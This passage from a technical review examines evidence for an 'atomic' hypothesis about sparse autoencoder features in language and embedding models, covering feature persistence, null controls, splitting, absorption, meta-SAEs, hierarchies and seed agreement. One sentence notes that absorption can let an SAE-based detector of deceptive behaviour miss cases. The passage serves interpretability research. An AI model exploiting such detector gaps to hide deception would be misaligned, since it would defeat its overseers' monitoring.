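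Prevalence predicted matches here too. For each feature, they used the lower of its prevalences in the two mixtures, because the theory's guarantee covers only atoms that are common in both. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.93 in all eight comparisons of mixtures without shared datasets (two pairs, in both directions, for two models).

### Is PCA a hard enough baseline?

Peng and colleagues ran PCA on each mixture as a baseline, to check whether the mixtures were so alike that any method would find the same directions in them. At most 15% of the principal components matched between mixtures, and the median was 1%. They conclude that similar data can't be the only reason the SAEs agree.

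This is fair, but PCA is easy to beat. Its directions are well defined only if they differ clearly in variance. If three independent features vary by the same amount, PCA may return any three perpendicular directions in the space they span, including one equally close to all three, which has a cosine of only 0.58 with each. In vectors with thousands of dimensions, many components typically have nearly equal variances, and a slight change in the data can blend them. So PCA directions may fail to match even when the two mixtures are similar and contain the same features.

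Independent component analysis (ICA) would be a harder test. It looks for directions whose strengths are as statistically independent of each other as possible, so it can identify directions that variance alone can't. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) applied ICA and PCA separately to word embeddings in each of seven languages. The ICA axes were nearly the same across languages, while the PCA axes matched much less clearly.

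Peng and colleagues did not test whether the directions ICA finds match across the training mixtures as well as SAE features do. If they did, that would support the idea that some directions are special. It would not be evidence for a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions, because ICA finds no more directions than the space has dimensions.

### Two models and "platonic" atoms

The theory concerns one model at a time. Peng and colleagues go further and suggest that different models may use the same atoms. If f and f′ are the representations of two models, the idea is that

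f(x) = Az(x) and f′(x) = A′z(x)

with the same strengths z(x) in both. The directions in A and A′ can be completely different and can even have different numbers of dimensions. One could rotate all of a model's vectors without losing any information, so there is no reason for two models to choose the same directions. What they would share is the list of features and how strongly each text has them.

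Peng and colleagues call these shared features platonic atoms, after the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that the representations of different AI models are becoming more alike. They suggest that larger models might learn more of a common set of atoms, which would explain the growing similarity.

"The Atomic Representation Hypothesis for Language Models" tests this by matching features between the Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, using their activations on the 89.2 million texts that both models had processed. Between the two SAEs with 131,072 features each, about 11,000 pairs (8% of the features) had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had a correlation of at least 0.5. The number of matches grew with SAE size, while the share of features with a match generally fell.

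The matches include features for mechanical bearings, comments in source code, and species of milkvetch. Two features with a moderate correlation can overlap without being the same feature. For example, a pair of features for telescopes has a correlation of 0.60, so it counts as a match only at the lower threshold. The Nemotron feature is also active on texts about microscope lenses and a spectrometer, but the Gemini feature is not.

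The 11,000 matches are far more than chance would produce, but over 90% of the features have no match at 0.7. Some of the mismatch may have technical causes. Gemini received up to 10,000 characters of each text and Nemotron only 256 tokens, so the models sometimes processed different amounts of the same passage. The SAEs are also imperfect, and at this size even SAEs for a single model might share only a minority of their features. But the result is just as compatible with two models that share some features and otherwise represent the world with different ones.

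Some of the agreement may come from the texts themselves. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) checked this by comparing the SAE features of a small language model, Pythia-70m, with those of a copy with random weights. The features were slightly similar, which suggests that simple properties of the text, such as the presence of a particular word, can make features agree without any learning. Because the similarity was small, this probably explains only part of what two trained models have in common. Nobody has reported the same control for the embedding models.

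The fourth prediction in the earlier version of the theory, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (ICML 2026), was that different models share features. The later version has three predictions and treats platonic atoms as a further hypothesis. This arrangement is better because nothing in Postulate 1 connects one model to another. Two models could each have a unique set of atoms with none in common.

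Peng and colleagues argue that any economical way of describing the world may be pushed toward the same concepts. They note that nearly all human languages have words for things like rivers, knees and the colour red. The analogy is suggestive, but people everywhere also have similar bodies and surroundings, so economy need not be the main reason. AI models have a similar overlap, since they learn from much the same human writing.

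### Could features be stable without atoms?

If the vectors contained only clusters of similar texts, and no atoms that combine, a small SAE would use its directions for the largest clusters. A larger SAE would represent those and smaller ones too. SAEs trained on different datasets would find the clusters that both datasets contain, and more prevalent features would persist more often. Clusters alone could therefore produce everything that P1 and P2 predict.

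In the theory's terms, this would be an atomic dictionary with K = 1, in which each text has a single atom, its cluster. Matching features between SAEs doesn't test whether atoms combine. Testing that would require checking whether features keep their directions and meanings in rare or new combinations.

There is some evidence that the features aren't simple clusters of texts. In the largest Gemini SAE, a text about hash browns can activate features for food, potatoes and hash browns at once. These features can't be separate clusters if they share a text, but they could be nested ones.

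A more specific worry is that an SAE may learn features for phrases that are frequent in its training data. One feature in the same SAE responds to the note on food labels that daily values assume a diet of 2,000 calories, and all five of its example texts are nearly identical. Another responds to a fixed template that lists the percentages of fat, carbohydrate and protein in a food. If a corpus contains thousands of near-copies of a sentence, their vectors are almost the same, and a large SAE can reduce its error by giving those vectors their own direction.

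Such a direction could persist in every larger SAE even though it mixes several atoms, because it does better than the separate atoms when k is too small to use all the atoms in the sentence. Theorem 2 rules this out by assuming that the strengths of active atoms vary freely, which is not true of repeated text. A phrase common to several datasets, such as a standard way of asking a question, would also produce matches across training mixtures. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus may contain duplicates, but they did not repeat the tests without them.

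Repeated phrases can't fully explain the persistent features either. The cheese feature in the Gemini SAE is active on titles in English, French and Japanese, and the potato feature also responds to Russian. These texts share almost no words or even letters, so the features must reflect something the model has learned about meaning. We don't know how many of the persistent features are like this. Measuring the variety of texts that activate each one would help a great deal.

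The simulations described earlier don't settle the matter, because all of the artificial data contained atoms. When persistence is measured by activation, fewer features persist in the real SAEs than in the simulated ones, even at an easier threshold. The cause could be a poor choice of k, vectors that are not exact sums of atoms, or a partial absence of atoms. The paper lacks a simulation on data without freely combining atoms, such as nested clusters. If 70% of features also persisted in SAEs trained on such data, the result for real embeddings would be much weaker evidence for atoms.

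### Untrained models and scrambled data

A null control repeats an analysis on something that should lack the structure in question. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and, as a null control, on copies with random weights. They had another language model explain what each feature responds to, then tested whether the explanation could be used to identify the tokens on which the feature was active.

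The random models often scored nearly as well as the trained ones. As a further control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. So a model doesn't need training to produce features that people can interpret, as long as each token has a consistent vector. The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

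One explanation Heap and colleagues consider is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and that random networks largely preserve this sparsity. The stability of SAE features could also come from the text. If an untrained embedding model simply averaged a fixed random vector for each word, a short question would be a sum of a few directions from a shared set, and SAEs of different sizes might well agree on the directions for common words. The atomic hypothesis would be more or less true of this model, with words as its atoms, but we could infer nothing from this about what models learn. Peng and colleagues don't report testing an untrained embedding model, so we can't say how much of the 70% would remain.

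In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) applied null controls to the stability of SAEs trained on a particle physics network, which classifies the sprays of particles produced in simulated collisions. They trained SAEs on the network's activations, on those of an untrained copy, and on scrambled activations. They scrambled these by shuffling each neuron's values separately across particles, which keeps the distribution of those values but destroys the relationships between neurons.

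They then counted the features that reappeared under a different seed with an absolute cosine above 0.9. In a middle layer, 6.0% of the features from the real network reappeared, compared with 21.9% from the scrambled data. In a later layer, with one choice of settings, 74% of the features from the scrambled data reappeared. The features that agreed best therefore could not have reflected anything the network had learned about combinations of neurons.

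Neeraj and Sarkar attribute this to the coordinate axes. After the shuffling, each neuron varies independently, so the axes are a special set of directions, and SAEs find them easily. Stability is evidence that the data have preferred directions, but those directions may be an accident of the network's coordinate system. This network has only 128 dimensions and doesn't process language, so the figures don't carry over to text embeddings. Training SAEs on shuffled text embeddings would show whether the same thing happens there.

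SAEs can also end up with similar features just because they started from the same weights. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) criticises tests of one type of SAE for this reason: all runs began with the same directions, so they may have stayed similar even if training did nothing to bring them together. This is unlikely to explain the results of Peng and colleagues, since changing the seed of the smaller SAE barely altered its share of persistent features.

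A high rate of matching directions between SAEs is better evidence that training has found something in the vectors than a high interpretability score is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on layers of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with versions whose directions or activation patterns were wholly or partly random. These versions had an average interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and worked about equally well for editing a model's behaviour. But SAEs with directions fixed at independent random values would have almost no matches with each other, because the vectors have thousands of dimensions.

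### Inner layers

Apart from some of the controls, all the language results so far are for finished text embeddings. The inner layers of a text-generating model hold a vector for each token, and sparsity and the set of features could be quite different there.

The nearest equivalent to the size test on inner layers is *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), which compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of a transformer for molecules. In early layers, over 80% of the smaller SAE's features matched a feature in the larger one with a cosine above 0.9, a much stricter threshold than 0.7. Agreement varied with depth, and early layers may be the easiest case because they tend to represent simple properties of individual tokens. The study also did not require one-to-one matches.

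Leask, Bussmann and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They showed that SAEs are incomplete by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, a technique they call stitching. They argue that SAEs therefore don't provide a unique and complete list of atomic features. Incompleteness alone doesn't contradict the theory of Peng and colleagues, under which an SAE with fewer features than there are atoms must miss some. The disagreement is about whether the features a small SAE does find belong on the complete list of atoms.

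Comparisons between seeds give mixed results for inner layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found the relationship that the recovery principle predicts in a layer of GPT-2, an older language model. Features that reappeared in nearly all SAEs were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for features that reappeared in almost none.

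None of these studies both follows features through a long series of SAE sizes and changes the training data. The evidence for P1 and P2 will come mainly from two embedding models and one group of researchers until someone does both on the inner layers of a text-generating model.

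## Feature splitting, hierarchies and composite features

A learned feature can reappear in every larger SAE and still be a mixture of simpler features. As SAEs grow, broad features split into narrow ones or develop gaps in what they cover, and many of the narrow features look like combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues found that small SAEs are incomplete and concluded that the features of large ones are often not atomic. Peng and colleagues accept these observations but attribute them to SAEs that have too few features or may activate too few at once.

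### How features split

Bricken and colleagues were the first to describe feature splitting. One of their smaller SAEs had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

Splitting of this kind does little harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Anyone who needs a detector for the letter can use both features together.

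Leask and colleagues used stitching experiments to measure how much of a larger SAE consists of such fragments. They added a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the combined SAE represented the same thing twice. They used eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, for a middle layer of GPT-2 Small.

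Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smallest SAE. Adding these features lowered the error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it.

The other 879 features overlapped with features of the smaller SAE. Swapping such features into a smaller SAE, in place of the ones they resembled, almost always reduced the number of active features. But some of these overlapping features resembled several features of the smaller SAE. Simple splitting doesn't explain this, because a feature produced by splitting should resemble only the feature it came from.

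Leask and colleagues explain composite features with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and it then represents a blue square with two active features. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so it uses only one active feature for a blue square. Training that rewards sparsity therefore favours the nine combinations.

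### Are the narrow features or the broad ones basic?

On one reading of feature splitting, the narrowest features are the true ones. A model might have separate features for base64 letters and base64 digits, with similar directions, and a small SAE would combine them into one because it has no room for both. On the other reading, the narrow features are composites. The model would have one feature for base64 and one for digits, and the larger SAE would have merged them into a feature for base64 digits so that one feature is active instead of two.

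Split features tend to have similar directions, but this doesn't show whether they are composites or true narrow features. Composites are similar because they share an atom, while true narrow features could be similar because they occur in related texts, as happened in the toy networks of Prieto and colleagues.

In the coloured-shapes example, the answer can depend on how the strengths vary. If every colour and shape always has strength 1, the nine combinations describe every vector exactly with one active feature, while the six simple features need two. By the standard of Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, the nine combinations are then the atoms, even though it seems natural to break a blue square into "blue" and "square". If the two strengths vary separately, so that some texts are mostly about the colour and others mostly about the shape, the six simple features can reproduce every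 vector but nine fixed mixtures can't. The second reading therefore requires parts whose strengths vary independently, not just a decomposition that looks sensible.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is a more troublesome form of splitting because the broad feature remains and looks intact. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma SAE that seems to detect tokens starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such tokens but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word is active instead.

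The "short" feature also contains information about the first letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But on the word "short" it is about five times as active as the main feature usually is, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

To check that the model uses this information, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and measured how much the answer depended on each SAE feature. Setting the "short" feature to zero had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from that feature before setting it to zero.

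They also prove that absorption lowers the loss of an SAE with a penalty on activations. Let f₁ be the direction of a parent feature and f₂ that of its child, perpendicular to each other and both with strength 1 whenever they are present. The child never occurs without the parent. For any number δ between 0 and 1, the SAE can use these two learned features:

- The broad one has the direction f₁ and the probe f₁ − δf₂.
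- The narrow one has the direction f₂ + δf₁ and the probe f₂.

On a text with the parent alone, only the broad feature is active, and the reconstruction is f₁. On a text with both parent and child, the broad feature has activation 1 − δ and the narrow one has activation 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂. This is exact for any δ, but the total activation is 2 − δ. The penalty therefore pushes δ up to 1, where the broad feature is inactive whenever the child is present.

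In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the parent feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the child feature on 5%. Full absorption lowers the average total activation of the two learned features from 0.30 to 0.25, and the SAE learned this solution. When the parent and child occurred independently, the SAE recovered both perfectly.

The hierarchical theorem of Peng and colleagues avoids absorption by letting the strengths of parent and child vary over the whole range from 0 to 1. Slight variation in the parent's strength wasn't enough in an experiment by Chanin and colleagues, where the broad learned feature returned only as a weak correction. That feature's activation was 0.22 when parent and child were both at strength 1, and zero when the parent was at 0.75. The SAE in this experiment was trained with a penalty that absorption directly reduces. A top-k SAE has no such penalty, so absorption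 helps mainly when the SAE has too few active features, but top-k SAEs trained on Llama 3.2 1B also showed absorption.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that a linear probe classified correctly but on which all of the SAE's main features for that letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption only if one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, affected the model's answer much more than any other feature did. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma-2-2B SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each, and it was more common in larger or sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher, since the test leaves out cases where the broad feature is weakly active or several narrow features together take its place.

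This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an SAE feature to detect, say, deceptive behaviour. The feature may look right on every example a person inspects and still miss cases where a narrower feature activates instead. Chanin and colleagues doubted that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would be enough to solve this.

### Taking directions apart with meta-SAEs

If a narrow feature is a composite, its direction should be roughly a sum of a few simpler directions. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (2024), Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce and Patrick Leask looked for such sums by training a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the first SAE's directions instead of the model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 Small SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features, called meta-features, with about four active per direction.

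The direction of a feature for Albert Einstein had six active meta-features:

| Meta-feature | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Bussmann and colleagues argue that we should expect composite features. A text about Einstein always involves a famous German physicist, so the sparsest solution is for the Einstein feature to add all of those properties by itself, absorbing several parent features at once.

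Bussmann and colleagues also tracked how features split in larger SAEs. In an SAE with 24,576 features, a feature for the word "talk" had a single meta-feature, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, it split into seven features, most of which combined that meta-feature with others. For instance, the feature for "talk" as a noun added meta-features for verbs used as nouns and for conversations. The meta-SAE used here was trained on the pooled directions of eight SAEs. A direction that occurs in SAEs of several sizes appears more often in this data, and they suspect that this is largely why the broad "talk" feature had only one meta-feature.

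In the later paper, Leask and colleagues tested whether the decompositions make sense. They gave a language model descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the matching feature out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so a rough description was often enough.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. This is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. The decompositions are real but incomplete. The six meta-features of the Einstein direction would account for only about 37% of its squared length if they were perpendicular. The rest may be noise or a component specific to Einstein. A defender of the atomic hypothesis could say that the model has an Einstein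 atom, along with atoms for science, fame and Germany, and that the SAE has added them together.

There is some evidence that the parts can be changed separately. In an informal experiment, Bussmann and colleagues found a combination of meta-features that made GPT-2 associate Tokyo with the French language and the euro while still placing it in Japan. With ordinary features, they could only swap the whole Tokyo feature for the Paris one.

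But there is no more reason to think that meta-features are atoms than that other learned features are. Many meta-features closely match features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features, and replacing the meta-SAE's directions with those of ordinary small SAEs made its reconstructions only slightly worse. Bussmann and colleagues say they would not be surprised if meta-features were about as atomic as the features of an ordinary SAE of the same size.

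### Pets, cats and dogs

Peng and colleagues use the name "molecule" for a learned direction that mixes several atoms. Their example has one parent atom, "pet", and two child atoms, "cat" and "dog". Every text in this family has the pet atom and one of the children, all with strength 1. The best solution depends on how many learned features the SAE can spare for the family:

| Learned features | Their directions, before scaling | Active on a cat text | Reconstruction of a cat text |
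|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 pet + cat + dog | The only feature | pet + ½ cat + ½ dog |
| Two | pet + cat; pet + dog | The first feature | pet + cat |
| Three | pet; cat; dog | The pet and cat features | pet + cat |

With one feature, the direction is a mixture, but the feature is active on every pet text, so it looks like a pet detector. With two features, neither covers the whole family, and a researcher would report that "pet" has split. With three, the pet feature returns. In the model, this is why broad features are temporarily lost at intermediate sizes, which is called mesoscale feature splitting.

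The example doesn't explain why an SAE would move from two features to three, since two already reconstruct both kinds of text exactly, with one active feature instead of two. As with the coloured shapes, the reason has to be variation in the strengths. If a text has "pet" at strength 1 and "cat" at 0.6, the pet-and-cat molecule comes closest with 0.8 of each, which leaves a squared error of 0.08. The three-feature solution has no error. An SAE would use a third direction for the family only if this reduces error more than using the direction elsewhere, so parents should return first in common families whose strengths vary a lot.

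### The hierarchy test

The prediction that sufficiently large SAEs recover both parents and children (P3) needs hierarchies with known members. Peng and colleagues built three:

- **Prefixes:** the 200,000 most common English words, grouped by their first letter (26 groups) and first two letters (216 groups).
- **Cities:** 69,182 cities, grouped into 87 countries and six continents.
- **Species:** 123,495 species with their scientific and common names, grouped at six levels from kingdom to genus (499 groups).

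For each group and each SAE, they used half the data to choose the single feature and threshold that best picked out the group's members, then measured the F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in the SAE with either 65,536 or 131,072 features. In larger SAEs, more parent–child pairs also had one good feature for the parent and a separate one for the child.

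Larger SAEs have more features to choose from, so better scores for narrow groups such as genera are unsurprising. The scores for broad groups are more informative, because if larger SAEs only replaced broad features with narrower ones, finding one feature for all animals or for all words starting with "a" should get harder.

The test on cities is the weakest of the three. Peng and colleagues embedded questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because no SAE could reliably detect the continent otherwise. They used a different question for countries. The result shows that an SAE can contain features for both continents and countries, but not that both are active on the same text. It also suggests that a country's feature can be active on a text when its continent's feature is not, so the hierarchies in a model need not match those in the world.

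The prefix "a" in the Gemini SAEs is the clearest case of a broad feature that disappears and returns. As the SAEs grow, the score of its best feature falls and then rises again. The same happens for some other letters. The next table gives, for each two-letter prefix, the share of words on which a feature is active.

| SAE size | Learned feature | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
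|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

This looks like absorption. At 2,048 features, the SAE also has good features for "ap" and "as", and the "a" feature misses most of the words covered by these three narrower features. The "a" feature is still active on every "ah" word, and this SAE has no good "ah" feature. In the largest SAE, "a" and "ab" are active together on most "ab" words, as P3 predicts.

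### Size or sparsity?

The two largest SAEs are also the only ones in the main series with k = 128, so the rise in the scores could come from k instead of size. When Peng and colleagues retrained smaller SAEs with k = 128, the U shape for "a" disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from setting k too low.

This changes how we should interpret the recovery of "a". In the pet example, a family can lose its parent because it has too few directions or because too few of them can be active at once. The experiment supports the second cause, since the small SAEs never lose the broad feature when k is high enough, so there is nothing for a larger SAE to recover.

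The result is evidence against the view that larger SAEs must keep replacing broad features with narrower ones. It is weaker evidence for atoms, because an SAE with active features to spare can keep a broad feature alongside the narrow ones whenever this reduces the error, even if the model has no unique set of basic features.

A higher k is not always better, since persistence mostly fell when the smaller SAEs had k = 128. A plausible explanation under the theory is that a small SAE covers only the most common atoms, so it has directions for only some of the K atoms active on a text. If k is higher than the number of active atoms it covers, the SAE has to use its extra active features to fit the remainder, and these features may not correspond to anything in particular. The best k would then grow with the SAE, as k does in the original series.

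In the first-letter tests on Gemma, Chanin and colleagues also found that SAEs with few active features tended to miss cases, while those with many tended to give false alarms. The best features came from SAEs with about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model's layers and about 50 to 100 in the second half. The best number also varied from letter to letter, so no single number suits everything a model represents.

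*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies this problem. Peng and colleagues cite its finding that a badly chosen k makes the learned directions correlated, and its suggestion to choose k by checking how close to perpendicular they are. This method has the advantage of needing no labels, but it could mislead if a model's real features have similar directions, as they did in Prieto and colleagues' toy networks.

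### The largest SAE as its own standard

Peng and colleagues need a list of atoms to show that features of small SAEs are molecules. They use the directions of their largest Gemini SAE, which they call proxy atoms.

One feature in the SAE with 4,096 features responds to the word "transform" but also to the question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", which is about the *Transformers* films and toys. Peng and colleagues wrote its direction as a weighted sum of proxy atoms, adding one at a time until the squared error was below 0.05. The largest weights were:

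- 0.68 for the word "transform"
- 0.20 for the *Transformers* franchise
- 0.17 for change in general
- 0.16 for electrical transformers
- 0.06 for transformations in mathematics, such as rotations

In the largest SAE, the question about autobots activates the franchise feature but not the "transform" feature, so this SAE separates meanings that the smaller one mixes.

The full sum has 17 terms, so the molecule is less simple than it appears from the list. The fit is still far too good to be chance, because 17 terms chosen the same way for a random direction would typically leave about 90% of its squared length unexplained.

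The prefix features have a similar structure. At 2,048 features, the "ab" direction is about 0.85 times the proxy atom for "ab" plus 0.36 times the one for "a", and the "ap" and "as" directions also include the "a" atom with a weight of about a third. At 131,072 features, each direction is by definition a single proxy atom with weight 1, because the proxy atoms are the directions of that SAE. This would be true even if every proxy atom were a composite.

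The two kinds of decomposition support opposite conclusions about which SAE's directions are more basic. Peng and colleagues write directions from a small SAE as sums of directions from a large one, and treat the large SAE's directions as atoms. Meta-SAEs decompose directions from a large SAE into sums of directions that resemble those of a small one, which makes the small SAE's directions look more basic. Both decompositions can be fairly accurate, so neither shows which directions are the atoms. A direct test would be to train a meta-SAE on the directions of the largest Gemini SAE. If those directions are atoms, they should have no good sparse decomposition into a smaller set.

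Comparing angles comes closer to such a test. Molecules that share an atom should have similar directions. If "ab" and "ap" each contain about 0.35 of "a" and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is about 0.12. This similarity should disappear once the SAE has a separate feature for "a". Peng and colleagues compared all pairs of the best features for 23 prefixes starting with "a", including "a" itself. The median cosine was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in the one with 131,072.

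The molecular model predicts this result, and unlike the weights of 1, the result could have been different. But k also rises from 64 to 128 between the two SAEs, so sparsity could again be the cause. A cosine near zero also doesn't show that the narrow directions are correct, because the direction of a child feature isn't unique, as with sport and tennis. The low cosines show only that the "a" feature now carries what the narrow features have in common.

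Even the largest SAE does not separate all the prefixes in the test, since its best feature for "ac" is also its best feature for "ak".

Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the SAEs in Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the largest of which had 34 million features. Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, were near its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Under the molecular model, these directions are similar because each contains an atom for the region. Since the SAE is so large, they predict that an overly strong sparsity penalty caused this. Retraining the SAE with a weaker penalty would test the prediction, because the angles between these features should grow if it is right.

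### Building the hierarchy in

Other researchers have changed the SAE so that it keeps broad features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses a series of nested dictionaries, from a small one up to the full set of features. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the vector by itself, and the loss adds up all of their errors. A "starts with S" feature in the smallest dictionary therefore has to activate on the word "short" even if a larger dictionary has a narrower feature for that word, because the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the vector without the narrower feature.

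The pet example suggests that hedging, described earlier, is a drawback here. If the smallest dictionary has room for only one feature for the family, the best direction for that dictionary is the mixture 2 pet + cat + dog. The feature is active on the right texts, but its direction is shifted towards those of its children, cat and dog. *Tree SAE* (Cao and colleagues, 2026) is another attempt to build hierarchy into the SAE's structure.

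Peng and colleagues expect that large ordinary SAEs with a suitable k will reduce the need for designs that impose a hierarchy. Ordinary SAEs are also a better test of the atomic hypothesis, because an imposed hierarchy is weak evidence of one in the model.

The paper's largest ordinary SAE for Gemini contains a great deal of hierarchy. One feature counted as the parent of another if it was active on at least about 70% of the child's texts and the child was active on at most half of the parent's. Removing links that skipped a level left 114,762 pairs, some of which form chains such as music, jazz and John Coltrane. Many broad features therefore stay active alongside narrower ones. But the threshold allows a parent to be inactive on almost a third of a child's texts, so some of these pairs may still involve absorption.

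## Do SAEs trained from different random seeds agree?

The hierarchies in the largest Gemini SAE come from a single training run. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. If a model has only one set of atoms, two SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds should have much the same features.

### How many features match

Paulo and Belrose trained two top-k SAEs with 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features twice, once by their directions and once by the encoder's probes, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features.

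Among nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some features might stay unmatched however many SAEs one trained.

Many unmatched features still looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted the feature's activity. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

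The share of matching features fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the SAE's size or k, and rose with longer training. Peng and colleagues found the same effect of size in their Gemini SAEs, where they compared directions only:

| SAE size | Features with a match under another seed |
|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) |

Only 303 features of the smallest SAE were persistent, so at least 167 have a match under the other seed but not in every larger SAE. The molecular model predicts this, since two small SAEs should learn the same mixtures. A match between two seeds is therefore weak evidence that a feature is an atom.

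### Three explanations for disagreement

The simplest explanation for disagreement is that the model has no unique set of atoms. Several dictionaries would then describe its vectors about equally well, and the seed would determine which one the SAE learns. SAEs should then disagree even with perfect training and unlimited data, and they could disagree about common features as much as rare ones. The atoms might also be non-unique in only part of the representation space, in which case SAEs trained from different seeds would agree everywhere else.

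Another possibility is that atoms exist but training stops at poor solutions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Each run would then miss different atoms. SAEs with a lower loss should agree more, and a dictionary assembled from the best features of many runs should reconstruct vectors better than a typical single run.

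Finally, atoms may exist, but the SAE may be unable to recover the rare ones. The recovery principle covers only atoms that are common compared with everything the SAE has to leave out. An SAE would use its remaining directions for mixtures of rare atoms, and the loss might hardly depend on which mixtures it learned. SAEs trained from different seeds should then agree on common features and disagree on rare ones. Larger SAEs should also share more features across seeds, even if those features are a smaller share of the total. In the Gemini SAEs, the number of matches grew 38-fold as the size grew 64-fold, which fits this prediction.

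The link with frequency is less consistent in Pythia. The most active features appeared in all nine of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, and the least active appeared in only one. But many unmatched features were active more often than features that all nine SAEs shared, so rarity doesn't fully explain why features go unmatched.

### Does more data help?

If seeds disagree because rare features have too few examples, more data should help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched their features to those of an SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2-2B, they report results for SAEs with a penalty on activations and for BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features per batch instead of per token:

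| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, activation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The shares also rose with data for Pythia-160M and for Qwen3-8B, a larger model.

SAEs needed far less training data to reconstruct activations well than to learn matching features. Ghosh and colleagues measured reconstruction by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's output and checking how well the model still predicted text. A score of 0 means the model did as badly as with the activations set to zero, and 1 means it did as well as with the original activations. The BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen3-8B scored 0.98 to 0.99 after 5 million tokens and 0.99 after 500 million, but only 1.1% of the features matched at 5 million tokens. Two SAEs can therefore preserve a model's predictions about equally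 well with largely different features.

This experiment varied the amount of data but probably not the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched features have the same position in both SAEs (2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). This would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights. SAEs with different seeds might agree even less than the SAEs in the table.

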